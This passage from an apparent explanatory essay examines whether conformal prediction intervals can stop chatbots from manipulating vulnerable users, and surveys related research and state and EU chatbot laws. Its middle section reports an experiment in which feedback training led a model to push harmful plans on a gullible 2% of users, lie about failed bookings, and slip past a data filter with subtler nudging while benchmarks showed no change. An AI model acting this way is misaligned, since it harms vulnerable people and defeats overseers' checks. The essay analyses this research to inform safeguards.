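Lee and Ren's method does not require repeated responses. It draws a random neighborhood of similar people, assigns two calibration people to it, and counts how often both belong to the neighborhood and both have wrong intervals. Using k people at a time instead of two gives what they call L^k-coverage, under which the share of neighborhoods with a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. But these miss rates are for neighborhoods, and the literal-minded user's neighborhood consists mostly of ordinary readers with similar recorded characteristics.

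Neither method limits who the unlucky people are, so every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania could still be among them. A third-moment bound would rule out the case where all of these users always get wrong intervals, but their miss rate could still be 56%.

### Starting from a few of the person's own responses

Second-moment coverage uses repeated responses from the calibration people but none from the new person. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that uses responses from both. It can be used when the developer already has a few responses from a group, but too few to calibrate on alone. The groups in the paper's examples are schools or districts, but a group could also be one person's responses.

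The developer can't simply add the new person to the calibration set. The proof treats all the people as interchangeable, and the new person's responses stop wherever the developer decided to make a prediction, while other people's histories ended for their own reasons. The solution is to lend the new person somebody else's history length:

1. Select calibration people who have given more responses than the new person has so far.
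2. Pick one of them at random, remove that person, and suppose that the new person will eventually give the same number of responses.
3. Use the first half of the new person's responses to pull the predictor towards their personal average, and do the same for each calibration person.
4. Find the cutoff as in hierarchical conformal prediction, including the errors on the new person's other responses. Count the responses they haven't given yet as infinite errors.

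The proof assumes that people are exchangeable, that the number of responses a person gives is unrelated to how they respond, and that each person's responses are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

In a simulation with 20 groups of 21 responses and α = 0.05, the intervals were infinite until the new group had 14 responses. They averaged 21.3 units wide with 15 responses and 15.8 with 20. Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of immigrants in California, with districts as groups and a target of 90%. With 20 earlier responses from the district, the intervals were 67% narrower than those from the older hierarchical method, and coverage was still 93.8%. Calibrating on the district alone gave infinite intervals with 15 or fewer responses, and with 20 it gave wider intervals than the new method.

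The weight in step 3 determines how much the predictor adapts to an unusual person. In the simulation with 20 earlier responses, the personal average counted for half. If the literal-minded user always moved 15 points more than predicted, this would correct about half of the error. But the default weight shrinks as the number of training groups grows, and with 10,000 people it would be about 0.1%. Mallick and colleagues describe their formula for the default weight as a heuristic, and a developer could choose a larger weight without losing the guarantee, as long as it applied to everyone.

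The guarantee is still an average over people, so an atypical reasoner could be among the 5% who get a wrong interval. The second assumption is also doubtful for chatbots, because people who are emotionally attached to one probably write more and may be easier to persuade. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations of this assumption did little damage in their experiments, but the proof no longer applies when the assumption fails.

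### Adjusting the interval after every miss

All these methods assume that a person's responses don't change over time. The online approach described earlier doesn't need this assumption. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the basic version, with a single cutoff, in 2021. Ramalingam and colleagues explain that its guarantee holds for any sequence of responses, even one that an adversary chooses, because the cutoff can't grow without limit.

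The arithmetic is short. Take a step size of 5 points and a target of 95%. A miss raises the cutoff by 4.75 points and a success lowers it by 0.25. After T responses with M misses, the cutoff has changed by

4.75M − 0.25(T − M) = 5(M − 0.05T).

If no error can exceed 100 points, a cutoff above 100 can only fall because it never misses. A cutoff below zero always misses, so it can only rise. The total change is therefore never more than 105 points, and the miss rate after T responses, M/T, is always within 21/T of 5%. That makes it at most 10% after 420 responses and at most 6% after 2,100.

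This guarantee holds for one user and requires no assumption about how that user thinks. It also suits the approval rule better than marginal coverage does, because the limit applies to sent messages rather than all proposed ones if the developer updates the cutoff only after messages that the system sends. Nobody observes the true belief shift, though, so any real version would have to rely on a substitute such as the user's own ratings.

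The earlier user with 200 conversations shows how the online method works in a crisis. The predictor always predicts a shift of 5 points, the cutoff is 20, the tolerance is 30, and each crisis message moves the user by 40 points. With a fixed cutoff, the rule approved all 10 crisis messages. With the online method, the first miss raises the cutoff to 24.75, so the top of the next interval is 29.75 and the rule approves the second message too. The second miss raises the cutoff to 29.5 and the rule blocks the third message, so the user receives two harmful messages instead of ten.

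But a long calm period before the crisis makes the rule less strict. If the user first has 40 calm conversations, with errors below 10 points in all of them, the cutoff falls from 20 to 10, and the rule then approves four harmful messages before it blocks one.

The long-run guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the number of misses. Höltgen points out that calibration concerns how many events will occur, not which ones, so it is useful only to someone who cares about each event equally. A wrong interval matters much more for a message to a suicidal user than for one about holiday plans. A developer could use the group version of the guarantee to require 95% coverage among the conversations in which this user seems distressed, but if there are only 10 such conversations, a long-run limit guarantees nothing.

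### Learning from the people it fails

To learn how often its intervals are wrong for a particular person, a developer has to test them against that person's own responses. If they are often wrong, the developer finds out only by getting that person wrong. Five correct intervals in a row rule out a personal miss rate of 50% or higher with 95% confidence. Ruling out 10% takes 29 in a row, and ruling out 5% takes 59. Until then, the person's protection comes from other people's data, which is least reliable for someone unlike everybody else.

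The developer could send new users only mild messages at first, but the resulting intervals would be valid only for mild messages, as they would be in a cautious calibration study. For example, the literal-minded user's responses might be perfectly predictable until that user receives a sarcastic message.

The messages may also change the person whose miss rate the developer is trying to learn. Dawid describes a version of this problem with an urn that contains one red ball and one green ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same color. Let red mean that the chatbot persuades the user. The first conversation has a 50% chance of success. If the chatbot succeeds three times in a row, the chance in the fourth conversation is 80%, and if it fails three times, the chance is 20%. Two people who start out identical can end up with very different rates, so a person's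 history reflects both what they were like at the start and how the conversations changed them. Real users may not follow this model, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's earlier conversations with an adviser, and whether they learned the right answers afterwards, did affect how easily it persuaded them later.

A personal history is most useful for someone whose reasoning is unusual but stable, like the literal-minded user. In a crisis it can be worse than no history, because 190 ordinary conversations give a narrow interval that is right only for ordinary days. The developer could discard the old responses at the first sign of a crisis, but the user would then have no history at the time when collecting one is most dangerous.

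## What does a valid interval prove about manipulation?

A system could manipulate a person even if 95% of that person's prediction intervals were right, in a crisis as well as on ordinary days. Each interval is a range around a predicted change in belief. To draw a conclusion about manipulation from that range, a developer has to assume that the calibration data recorded a real effect, that the size of the effect is what makes a message manipulative, and that the coverage guarantee still holds for the messages the system ends up sending.

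### The belief that nobody observes

A belief shift is the difference between a person's belief after a message, Y(1), and the belief they would have had without it, Y(0). Statisticians call this difference an individual treatment effect. Nobody ever observes both beliefs, but *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) shows how to construct conformal intervals for the effect using a randomized experiment.

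Suppose a coin flip decides which participants get the message. For a participant who got it, the developer knows Y(1) and can use data from the participants who didn't get it to compute a conformal interval for Y(0). Subtracting that interval from Y(1) gives an interval for the shift. For a new user, the developer knows neither belief and needs two intervals, each with 97.5% coverage. If the interval for Y(1) runs from 40 to 70 and the one for Y(0) from 35 to 60, the shift lies between 40 − 60 = −20 and 70 − 35 = 35 with at least 95% probability.

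An approval rule always faces this harder case, because it has to decide before the user has read the message. This case also requires more people, because a finite 97.5% interval needs at least 39. A vulnerable group that is calibrated separately must therefore include at least 39 members who get the message and 39 who don't. If the true shift were observable, 19 members would be enough.

Intervals that are valid for participants can be too narrow for new users. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which the two beliefs vary independently and by the same amount. Intervals that cover exactly 90% of participants cover only 75.5% of new people, and more data doesn't close the gap, because both beliefs are uncertain for a new person and only one is for a participant.

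Coverage is harder to guarantee with chat logs than with experiments. Tao and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features would respond alike to the message, whether or not they actually got it, and that everyone had some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it. They prove that any method that guarantees marginal coverage for every population meeting these assumptions has intervals of infinite expected length. For ordinary predictions, only conditional coverage required such intervals. Here even marginal coverage does, unless the developer knows each person's chance of getting the message, as in an experiment, or makes further assumptions. The theorem is for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't apply literally to a 100-point scale.

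*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) lists the assumptions of eleven published methods. Nine of them assume that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they respond. That assumption would constantly fail in a chatbot's logs, because the system writes each message in reply to the user's mood. Of the other two, one needs some experimental data and the other needs limits on how strong the hidden influence could be.

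### What a perfect experiment leaves open

A randomized experiment shows how beliefs are distributed with and without a message, but not how the message changes each person's belief. Suppose 40% of people who don't get the message believe that an investment is safe, compared with 50% of people who get it. The message may have convinced 10% of people and had no effect on the rest. Or it may have convinced 50% and dissuaded the 40% who would otherwise have believed it, changing 90% of people's minds. The experiment would produce the same data in both cases, however many people took part.

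*Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) shows that if the share of believers is between 5% and 95% both with and without the message, the only valid 95% interval for an individual's change includes all three possibilities: the message convinced them, had no effect, or dissuaded them.

There is an exception when few people hold a belief after the message. If at most 5% do, the message can't have convinced more than 5%, whatever they would have believed otherwise. A developer could use this for beliefs that hardly anyone should hold, such as that the chatbot is a trapped person. But the 5% limit would have to hold among people prone to delusions, so the developer would again need data from them.

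A similar problem arises on a rating scale. Suppose a message has no effect on anybody, and beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points in both halves of the experiment. By Zhang and Richardson's argument, every valid 95% interval must include shifts of about −33 and +33, because the data also fit a population in which people swapped places on the scale. Combining two 97.5% intervals gives −45 to 45. With a tolerance of 20 points, the approval rule would block the message even though it has no effect.

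Asking people what they believe beforehand can narrow the combined interval enough for the rule to approve the message. If the starting belief lets the developer predict each later belief with an error standard deviation of 4 points, the interval shrinks to about −18 to 18.

Using the starting belief in place of Y(0) makes the shift observable, so ordinary conformal prediction applies again. That's probably fine for a ten-minute conversation about an obscure proposition, but not over months. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good for them. The starting belief can also hide a chatbot's effect. If a chatbot sustains a delusion that the user would otherwise have recovered from in two months, the user's belief shows no change from the start but a large shift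 from what it would have been without the chatbot.

Some researchers try to estimate these "natural shifts" instead by modeling how people would have changed without the system. For a chatbot, though, "without the system" could mean a different chatbot, a talk with a friend or a night alone, and the estimated belief shift depends on which one the developer picks.

### Manipulation is more than a large shift

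Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition of manipulation. They sort the existing ones by four properties:

- **Incentives.** Changing the person's beliefs or behavior increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- **Intent.** The system acts as if it were planning how its behavior toward the person will serve some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
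- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

A belief-shift interval measures none of the first three and is only loosely related to the fourth. A doctor's evidence might move a patient's belief by 60 points without manipulation, while a hidden sales pitch might move it by 5 points and be manipulative by most definitions. A rule that approves shifts of up to 20 points would therefore block the doctor's evidence and approve the sales pitch, even with perfect intervals.

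Small shifts also add up. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system can't get a user addicted in one step but might over many. If a chatbot sends 20 messages that each move a user's belief 3 points in the same direction, the belief moves 60 points, even if every interval is right and every message is within the tolerance. The developer could instead set the tolerance for whole conversations or months, but then each calibration case would take that long, and the starting belief would be a worse substitute for Y(0).

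Akbulut and colleagues measure efficacy, which is whether people's beliefs and behavior change, separately from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. An interval for the belief shift concerns only efficacy. A model could use manipulative techniques on everyone without success, and its intervals would look excellent until a technique worked on someone.

### The harm rate among approved messages

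Even for a developer who cares only about large shifts, the guarantee covers all proposed messages, whereas users see only the approved ones. As with small groups, the developer has to divide α by a share, here the share a of proposals that the rule approves:

P(harmful, given approval) ≤ α/a.

At α = 0.05, an average of up to 50 out of 1,000 proposed messages can have wrong intervals. If the rule approves 400 messages and all 50 are among them, 12.5% of the messages that users receive are harmful. If a more cautious developer approves fewer messages, the guarantee is weaker, because the same 50 messages could make up a larger share of those approved.

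Approval severely weakens the bound for small groups. If minors receive 11% of proposed messages and the rule approves 40% of those, approved messages to minors are 4.4% of all proposals. That's less than α, so every one of them could be harmful. The bound for minors was 45% before we accounted for approval.

This worst case is plausible because approval tends to select for dangerous errors. The rule blocks a message when the predicted shift is large, so it approves messages to easily swayed people when the predictor wrongly predicts a small shift.

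Something similar happens in drug discovery, where chemists follow up only the compounds that a model marks as active. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of real data in which more than 30% of the predictions for these compounds were wrong, although the permitted miss rate across all compounds was 1%. If the overall miss rate stayed within that limit, the selected compounds were at most about 3% of the total.

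### Choosing among many messages

The bound α/a treats the proposed messages as given, but a system that writes several drafts and picks one can do more damage. Suppose it writes 20 messages for a user, and each has an independent 5% chance of a miss. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If we count only misses above the interval, at 2.5% each, the chance is still about 40%.

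Whether the user receives one of those messages depends on how the system chooses. If it picks at random, the chance that the user's shift is above the interval stays at 2.5%. If it uses information about the user that the predictor lacks to pick the message that will actually persuade them most, that chance could approach 40%. Misses for the same person are probably correlated, which lowers the figure. In the extreme case, where either all 20 shifts are above their intervals or none are, it is 2.5%.

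For a fixed number of drafts, the developer can compensate by dividing α by that number. With 20 drafts, this gives 99.75% intervals and keeps the chance of any miss to at most 5%, whether or not the misses are independent. It requires at least 399 calibration cases, all from the vulnerable group if that group has its own guarantee.

Training is harder to compensate for, because it changes which messages the system writes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that existing methods can give valid prediction sets for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) fixed beforehand. Using those sets to choose the policy removes the guarantee, because the policy then depends on the same data as the sets.

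### An experiment with 2% vulnerable users

Much of the worry that a system could learn to single out vulnerable people comes from an experiment that did not use intervals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and ran conversations between it and users simulated by other language models, who rated each conversation from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. About 128,000 opening situations covered four kinds of use. When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned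 harmful strategies in all four within a few rounds.

| Setting | What the model learned | Would a belief-shift interval reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | To encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user already wanted | Perhaps not, since the user already leaned that way |
| Booking a trip or table | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of booking | Only if someone thought to measure beliefs about the booking |
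| Advice on a risky choice | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead | Yes, if the predictor predicts the choice |
| Political questions | To agree with extreme views | Probably not, since the user already held them |

The last column is an inference from the behaviors, since the researchers didn't measure belief shifts. But it suggests that the approval rule would miss much of what they found, even with perfect coverage.

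Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users were sensible. Background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users shrank, and it persisted when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

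A marginal guarantee at α = 0.05 allows the intervals to be wrong for every member of a group that makes up 2% of users. Training for high ratings led the model to single out a group of about that size, though nobody intended it, because treating those users differently from the rest earned the most reward.

Ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language barely detected the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the version with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

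The mitigations had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model learned behavior that the filter let through. It stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The filter was the experiment's closest equivalent to an approval rule, though it screened training data rather than messages to users.

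The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning, which nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, which makes intent hard to establish even with the written reasoning.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers wrote both the vulnerability and the rewards for exploiting it into the simulation. They concede that some settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and another language model judged most of the behavior. Checks with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters found the same pattern, but all of these models are small by 2026 standards. The experiment proves that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small, recognizable minority, but it doesn't show how often this happens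 in real products.

### What has been added since

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later extended parts of this work, showing that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. It also cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosures about sycophancy as evidence that learning from user feedback carries risks in practice. In both this attack and Williams and colleagues' experiment, a few people's ratings determine what the model learns, though in the experiment those people were the victims rather than the attackers.

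Akbulut and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with real people, which Williams and colleagues had not done. However, they instructed the model to pursue a hidden goal, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to target anyone on its own. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure and detect manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities. No published study seems to have combined real users with targeting that emerges from training, and Williams and colleagues expected such a study to be very costly and ethically difficult. No one seems to have trained a chatbot against a conformal approval rule either, so it is unknown how quickly a model would find the cases the rule misses.

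### Repairs, and whose data they need

Statisticians have methods to correct for selection, known changes in the data and systems that change their own users, but none of these methods removes the need for data from vulnerable people.

**Selection.** Jin and Ren restore coverage among approved cases by comparing each one only with similar cases:

1. Fix the approval rule.
2. For each calibration case, check whether the rule would have approved it in the new message's place.
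3. Keep the cases that pass, and set the new interval from their errors alone.

At least 95% of approved messages then get a correct interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar construction in their textbook. If the developer later blocks some messages because the new interval is too wide, that is a second selection, and the guarantee may not hold for the messages that remain.

The guarantee is still an average over everyone who receives approved messages. To give distressed users their own guarantee, the developer needs at least 19 approved cases from them. That takes about 48 proposed messages, each to a different distressed user, if 40% are approved, and 190 if 10% are.

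If the developer knows how the users differ from the calibration participants, it can weight the participants to match. For example, if distressed people are ten times as common among users as among participants, each distressed participant counts ten times. Lei and Candès prove that this keeps marginal coverage if the weights are correct and people with the same features respond in the same way in both groups. If no participants are distressed, the required weight is infinite and the interval is infinitely wide. To get coverage for distressed users alone, the developer would have to give everyone else a weight of zero, which brings back the 19-person minimum.

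Weighting also works when the messages change. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses weights from a known past policy to cover the outcome of whichever action a new policy chooses. Prinster and colleagues go further and limit the new policy itself. They start with a policy known to be safe and let the new one produce each message at most β times as often as the safe one does. If 0.5% of a cautious chatbot's messages are harmful and β is 10, at most 5% of the new chatbot's messages can be harmful. Their method uses the safe policy's records to choose β, then discards drafts at random to enforce it.

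This is the most attractive repair for vulnerable people, because the data come from a chatbot that is cautious with them. But the 0.5% is also an average, and the 5% is informative about distressed users only if the 0.5% holds among them. The method can't approve a kind of message that the cautious chatbot never sends. It also assumes that people's responses to a given message stay the same. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on persuasion.

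An approval rule changes which messages people receive. Those messages change people's beliefs and therefore how they respond to the next message. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that change the population they predict, and aims for coverage at the point where retraining no longer changes the predictor. The strength of the feedback is a number L, which limits how much the population can change for a given change in the predictor.

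If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in all such settings and still give informative intervals. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. Nobody has measured L for a chatbot and its users.

The practical advice is to retrain until the predictor settles, then recalibrate on fresh data from the deployed system. If the predictor is still a distance ε from the point where it would settle, coverage falls by at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the population as a whole loses at most one percentage point of coverage. But one group could bear the entire loss. Minors, who make up 11% of users, could lose 9 points, and a group smaller than 1% of users could lose all its coverage.

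Recalibrating for a vulnerable group means recruiting its members again after each change to the system. With monthly updates and 39 people in each half of the experiment, the developer would recruit 936 distressed participants a year, 468 of whom would receive the messages. If one message in ten would move a distressed person past the tolerance, the developer would harm about 47 people a year to keep the guarantee up to date.

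## Which protections do not require knowing who is vulnerable?

Even a regularly updated guarantee for distressed users covers only those the system identifies as distressed. Some protections work without identifying who is distressed, but they also have drawbacks, many of which affect people who were never at risk.

### The strictest cutoff for everyone

A developer can calibrate separately for each group, then give every user the largest of the groups' cutoffs. Each calibrated group then has at least 95% coverage, even if the system misclassifies some minors as adults. The developer has to know who was vulnerable in the calibration study, but not which users are vulnerable.

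Suppose the tolerance is 30 points, and the cutoffs are 19.6 points for ordinary adults, 24 for minors and 29 for distressed users. The system proposes 1,000 messages to ordinary adults. It predicts a shift of 0 points for 400 of them, 5 for another 400 and 10 for the remaining 200. If the prediction errors for these adults follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 8 of the 1,000 messages would be harmful, which here means moving the reader by 30 points or more.

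| Cutoff applied to the adults | Messages approved | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own (19.6) | 1,000 | 0 | 8 |
| The minors' (24) | 800 | 195 | 3 |
| The distressed users' (29) | 400 | 593 | 0.5 |

The strictest cutoff blocks about 84 harmless messages to adults for each harmful one it stops. The ratio is worse if the aim is to protect distressed users. Suppose they make up 1% of users and adults 96%, both groups receive the same mix of messages, and the errors for distressed users also follow a bell curve. The cutoff then blocks about 1,600 harmless messages to adults for each harmful message to a distressed user that it stops.

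The guarantee covers only the groups in the calibration study. If the developer didn't recruit people who take figures of speech literally, 29 points may be too few for them. The αδ method would protect them without naming them if they were numerous enough, but with much wider intervals. Adding a group can only raise the common cutoff, and adding one with fewer than 19 people makes it infinite, which blocks every message to everyone. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to leave out the groups whose judgments are hardest to predict, and an auditor should ask which groups are missing.

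Similarly, a California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for children to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though most of the new duties start on July 1. Its definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough that it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A company can avoid most of the duties by identifying minors and keeping them out, but those minors then lose the service.

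### Holding back when the system is unsure

A less burdensome option is to restrict the system only in doubtful cases. It could stop trying to persuade a user, or switch to a protected mode, whenever the prediction interval is wide or the user's group is uncertain. ChatGPT already does this for age by applying its protections for teenagers when its age prediction is uncertain.

If the estimated probabilities are accurate, protecting everyone above a chosen risk threshold limits how many vulnerable people are missed. Suppose 700 of a million users have psychosis or mania. A threshold of 1% guarantees only that at most 10,000 cases are missed, which is more than exist. To guarantee missing at most 70 of the 700, the threshold has to be 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. Users would then get the ordinary mode only if their estimated risk was no more than a tenth of the average. For minors, who make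 up about 11% of users, a threshold of 1.1% would guarantee missing at most a tenth of them.

Holding back when predictions are uncertain doesn't protect users if the predictor is confidently wrong. Suppose a 15-year-old writes like an adult, and the models give a 0.1% chance that the user is a minor and an interval from −15 to 25 points for the change in belief. Nothing looks uncertain, so the system sends the message, and the teenager's belief moves by 45 points. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same data as the prediction, so both can be wrong if those data contain few people like this user. Holding back therefore helps users for whom the system's estimates show high uncertainty, but the worst errors may involve users who look ordinary.

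A rule can also depend on what a user says, rather than on an estimate of which group the user is in. An earlier California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes this as a duty towards users in general, so it covers an adult in a first crisis without a diagnosis or a label. But the user has to express the thoughts and the system has to detect them, and the tests with adults posing as teenagers showed that alerts can fail even when someone is explicit.

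The protected mode must also be safe, because a chatbot that goes silent when someone is in danger could do more harm than one that argues with them.

### Forbidding techniques

A developer can ban certain techniques, such as inventing a deadline or hiding the system's goal, whatever effect the predictor estimates they would have. The guarantee then concerns the system's messages instead of people's responses, which makes the evidence much easier to collect. Testers can pose as distressed users or have a language model simulate them, so they can check whether a chatbot invents deadlines without exposing a distressed person to manipulation. A developer needs 2,995 such conversations without a banned technique to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one.

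The testers still have to check each kind of user separately, because a chatbot that singles out a vulnerable 2%, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, could look good overall. Chatbots may also behave differently with simulated users than with real ones, as Akbulut and colleagues found.

Recognizing the techniques reliably is harder. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) scripted five fairly crude techniques, such as flattery and made-up memories, into a chatbot's messages. Two people who checked 150 messages agreed 90.7% of the time on whether a message contained one (Cohen's kappa 0.78). In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot pursue a hidden goal using any of 17 tactics. Two of the researchers labeled 100 of its replies, and their agreement gave kappas of only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's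 labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11).

A ban is easier to enforce against crude techniques than subtle ones. A developer who trains a chatbot against a detector of crude techniques may teach it subtle ones, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data. A hidden aim may leave no trace in the text, so an auditor would need to see the system's instructions and how the developer rewarded it in training. An honest and open argument could also still move a frightened teenager's beliefs by 60 points, because a ban doesn't limit how far beliefs move.

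New York has chosen this approach for minors. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026 that prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. The chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state attorney general can sue companies that break it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

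The New York law restricts certain chatbot features only for young users, so companies still need to know who is young. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one that doesn't require a government identity document. A company could avoid relying on the results by not using the restricted features with anyone.

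*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws by September 1. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common requirements are telling users that they're talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional.

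### Warning the user

Warnings leave the decision to the user. The two experiments with scripted or hidden manipulation mainly tested warnings. Warnings helped people resist the chatbot in both experiments, but people who were warned saw it as more biased only in the second.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 American adults plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot used a manipulative technique in 10 of its 28 messages, each time to steer a choice. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Some participants read about the techniques beforehand. Others saw a cartoon dog that barked when a separate model detected a manipulative technique, and some of them had to type a reply before they could continue.

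| Protection | Steered choices that participants followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no protection, with 13% of participants choosing the worse hotel compared with 50%. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who saw the warnings didn't report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. With 30 people per condition, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

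Nearly a third of the warnings were probably false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, a warning appeared for about 9 of the 10 scripted messages and about 4 of the 18 others, although human checkers found a technique in only 2% of those others. Participants may therefore have become more suspicious of the chatbot in general, and the results don't show whether they also rejected good advice.

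Smith and colleagues tested more detailed warnings on 488 American adults who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone towards risky investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by labels on each manipulative reply. Their beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without warnings. They also rated its advice as more biased (5.55 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.30) and trusted its intentions less.

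That is a 78% reduction in the average, but individual responses still varied widely, with standard deviations of 22.6 points with warnings and 25.0 without. If the shifts are normally distributed, about 23% of people moved by at least 20 points with warnings, compared with 43% without. Some of these shifts will be noise in how people use the scale. A developer who reported only the 78% would greatly overstate the protection for those who moved furthest.

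Many participants also went along with the chatbot after the warning. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged its motives. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its goal, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

The warnings in this experiment depended on the chatbot's plan, which named the tactic before each reply. The researchers had tried to detect tactics from the text alone but gave up. A chatbot that learned during training to manipulate people might have no such plan for a developer to read.

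Neither experiment included minors or recruited people in distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more followed more of the steered choices and reported less awareness of manipulation. The researchers measured trust afterwards, so they can't tell which caused which, but it would be a mistake to rely on these users to notice when they need protection. For someone with paranoid beliefs, a notice that the chatbot is secretly manipulating them might make things worse.

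### What European law asks about a person

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions cover only systems that materially distort someone's behavior, or aim to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

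The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how authorities should judge these cases. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, nobody has to intend the manipulation, so the Act can cover a chatbot that learned it from user feedback.

Under Article 5(1)(a), authorities first ask whether the technique would appreciably impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the targeted group. The idea comes from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The consumer test isn't statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people were misled. If the average is hard to assess or gives poor protection, for example because the manipulation is personalized or harms a specific vulnerable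 group, authorities may look at specific individuals instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that the average consumer's perspective may not help when an AI system tailors its messages to each person.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to decide, because the guidelines assume vulnerability already reduces that ability. The guidelines also recommend a precautionary approach when it is uncertain whether the system would harm vulnerable people.

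If the parents of a 15-year-old complain that a chatbot exploited their child's age, the developer might reply that its intervals are right for 95% of users. Article 5(1)(b) concerns the behavior of "that person or a person belonging to that group" and the harm that followed. The 95% figure establishes neither, and the intervals could still be wrong for this teenager and for 45% of all minors. A guarantee calibrated on minors would be more relevant, but it would still be an average over minors. Even a correct interval for this child would concern a belief, while the Act covers distorted behavior and harm.

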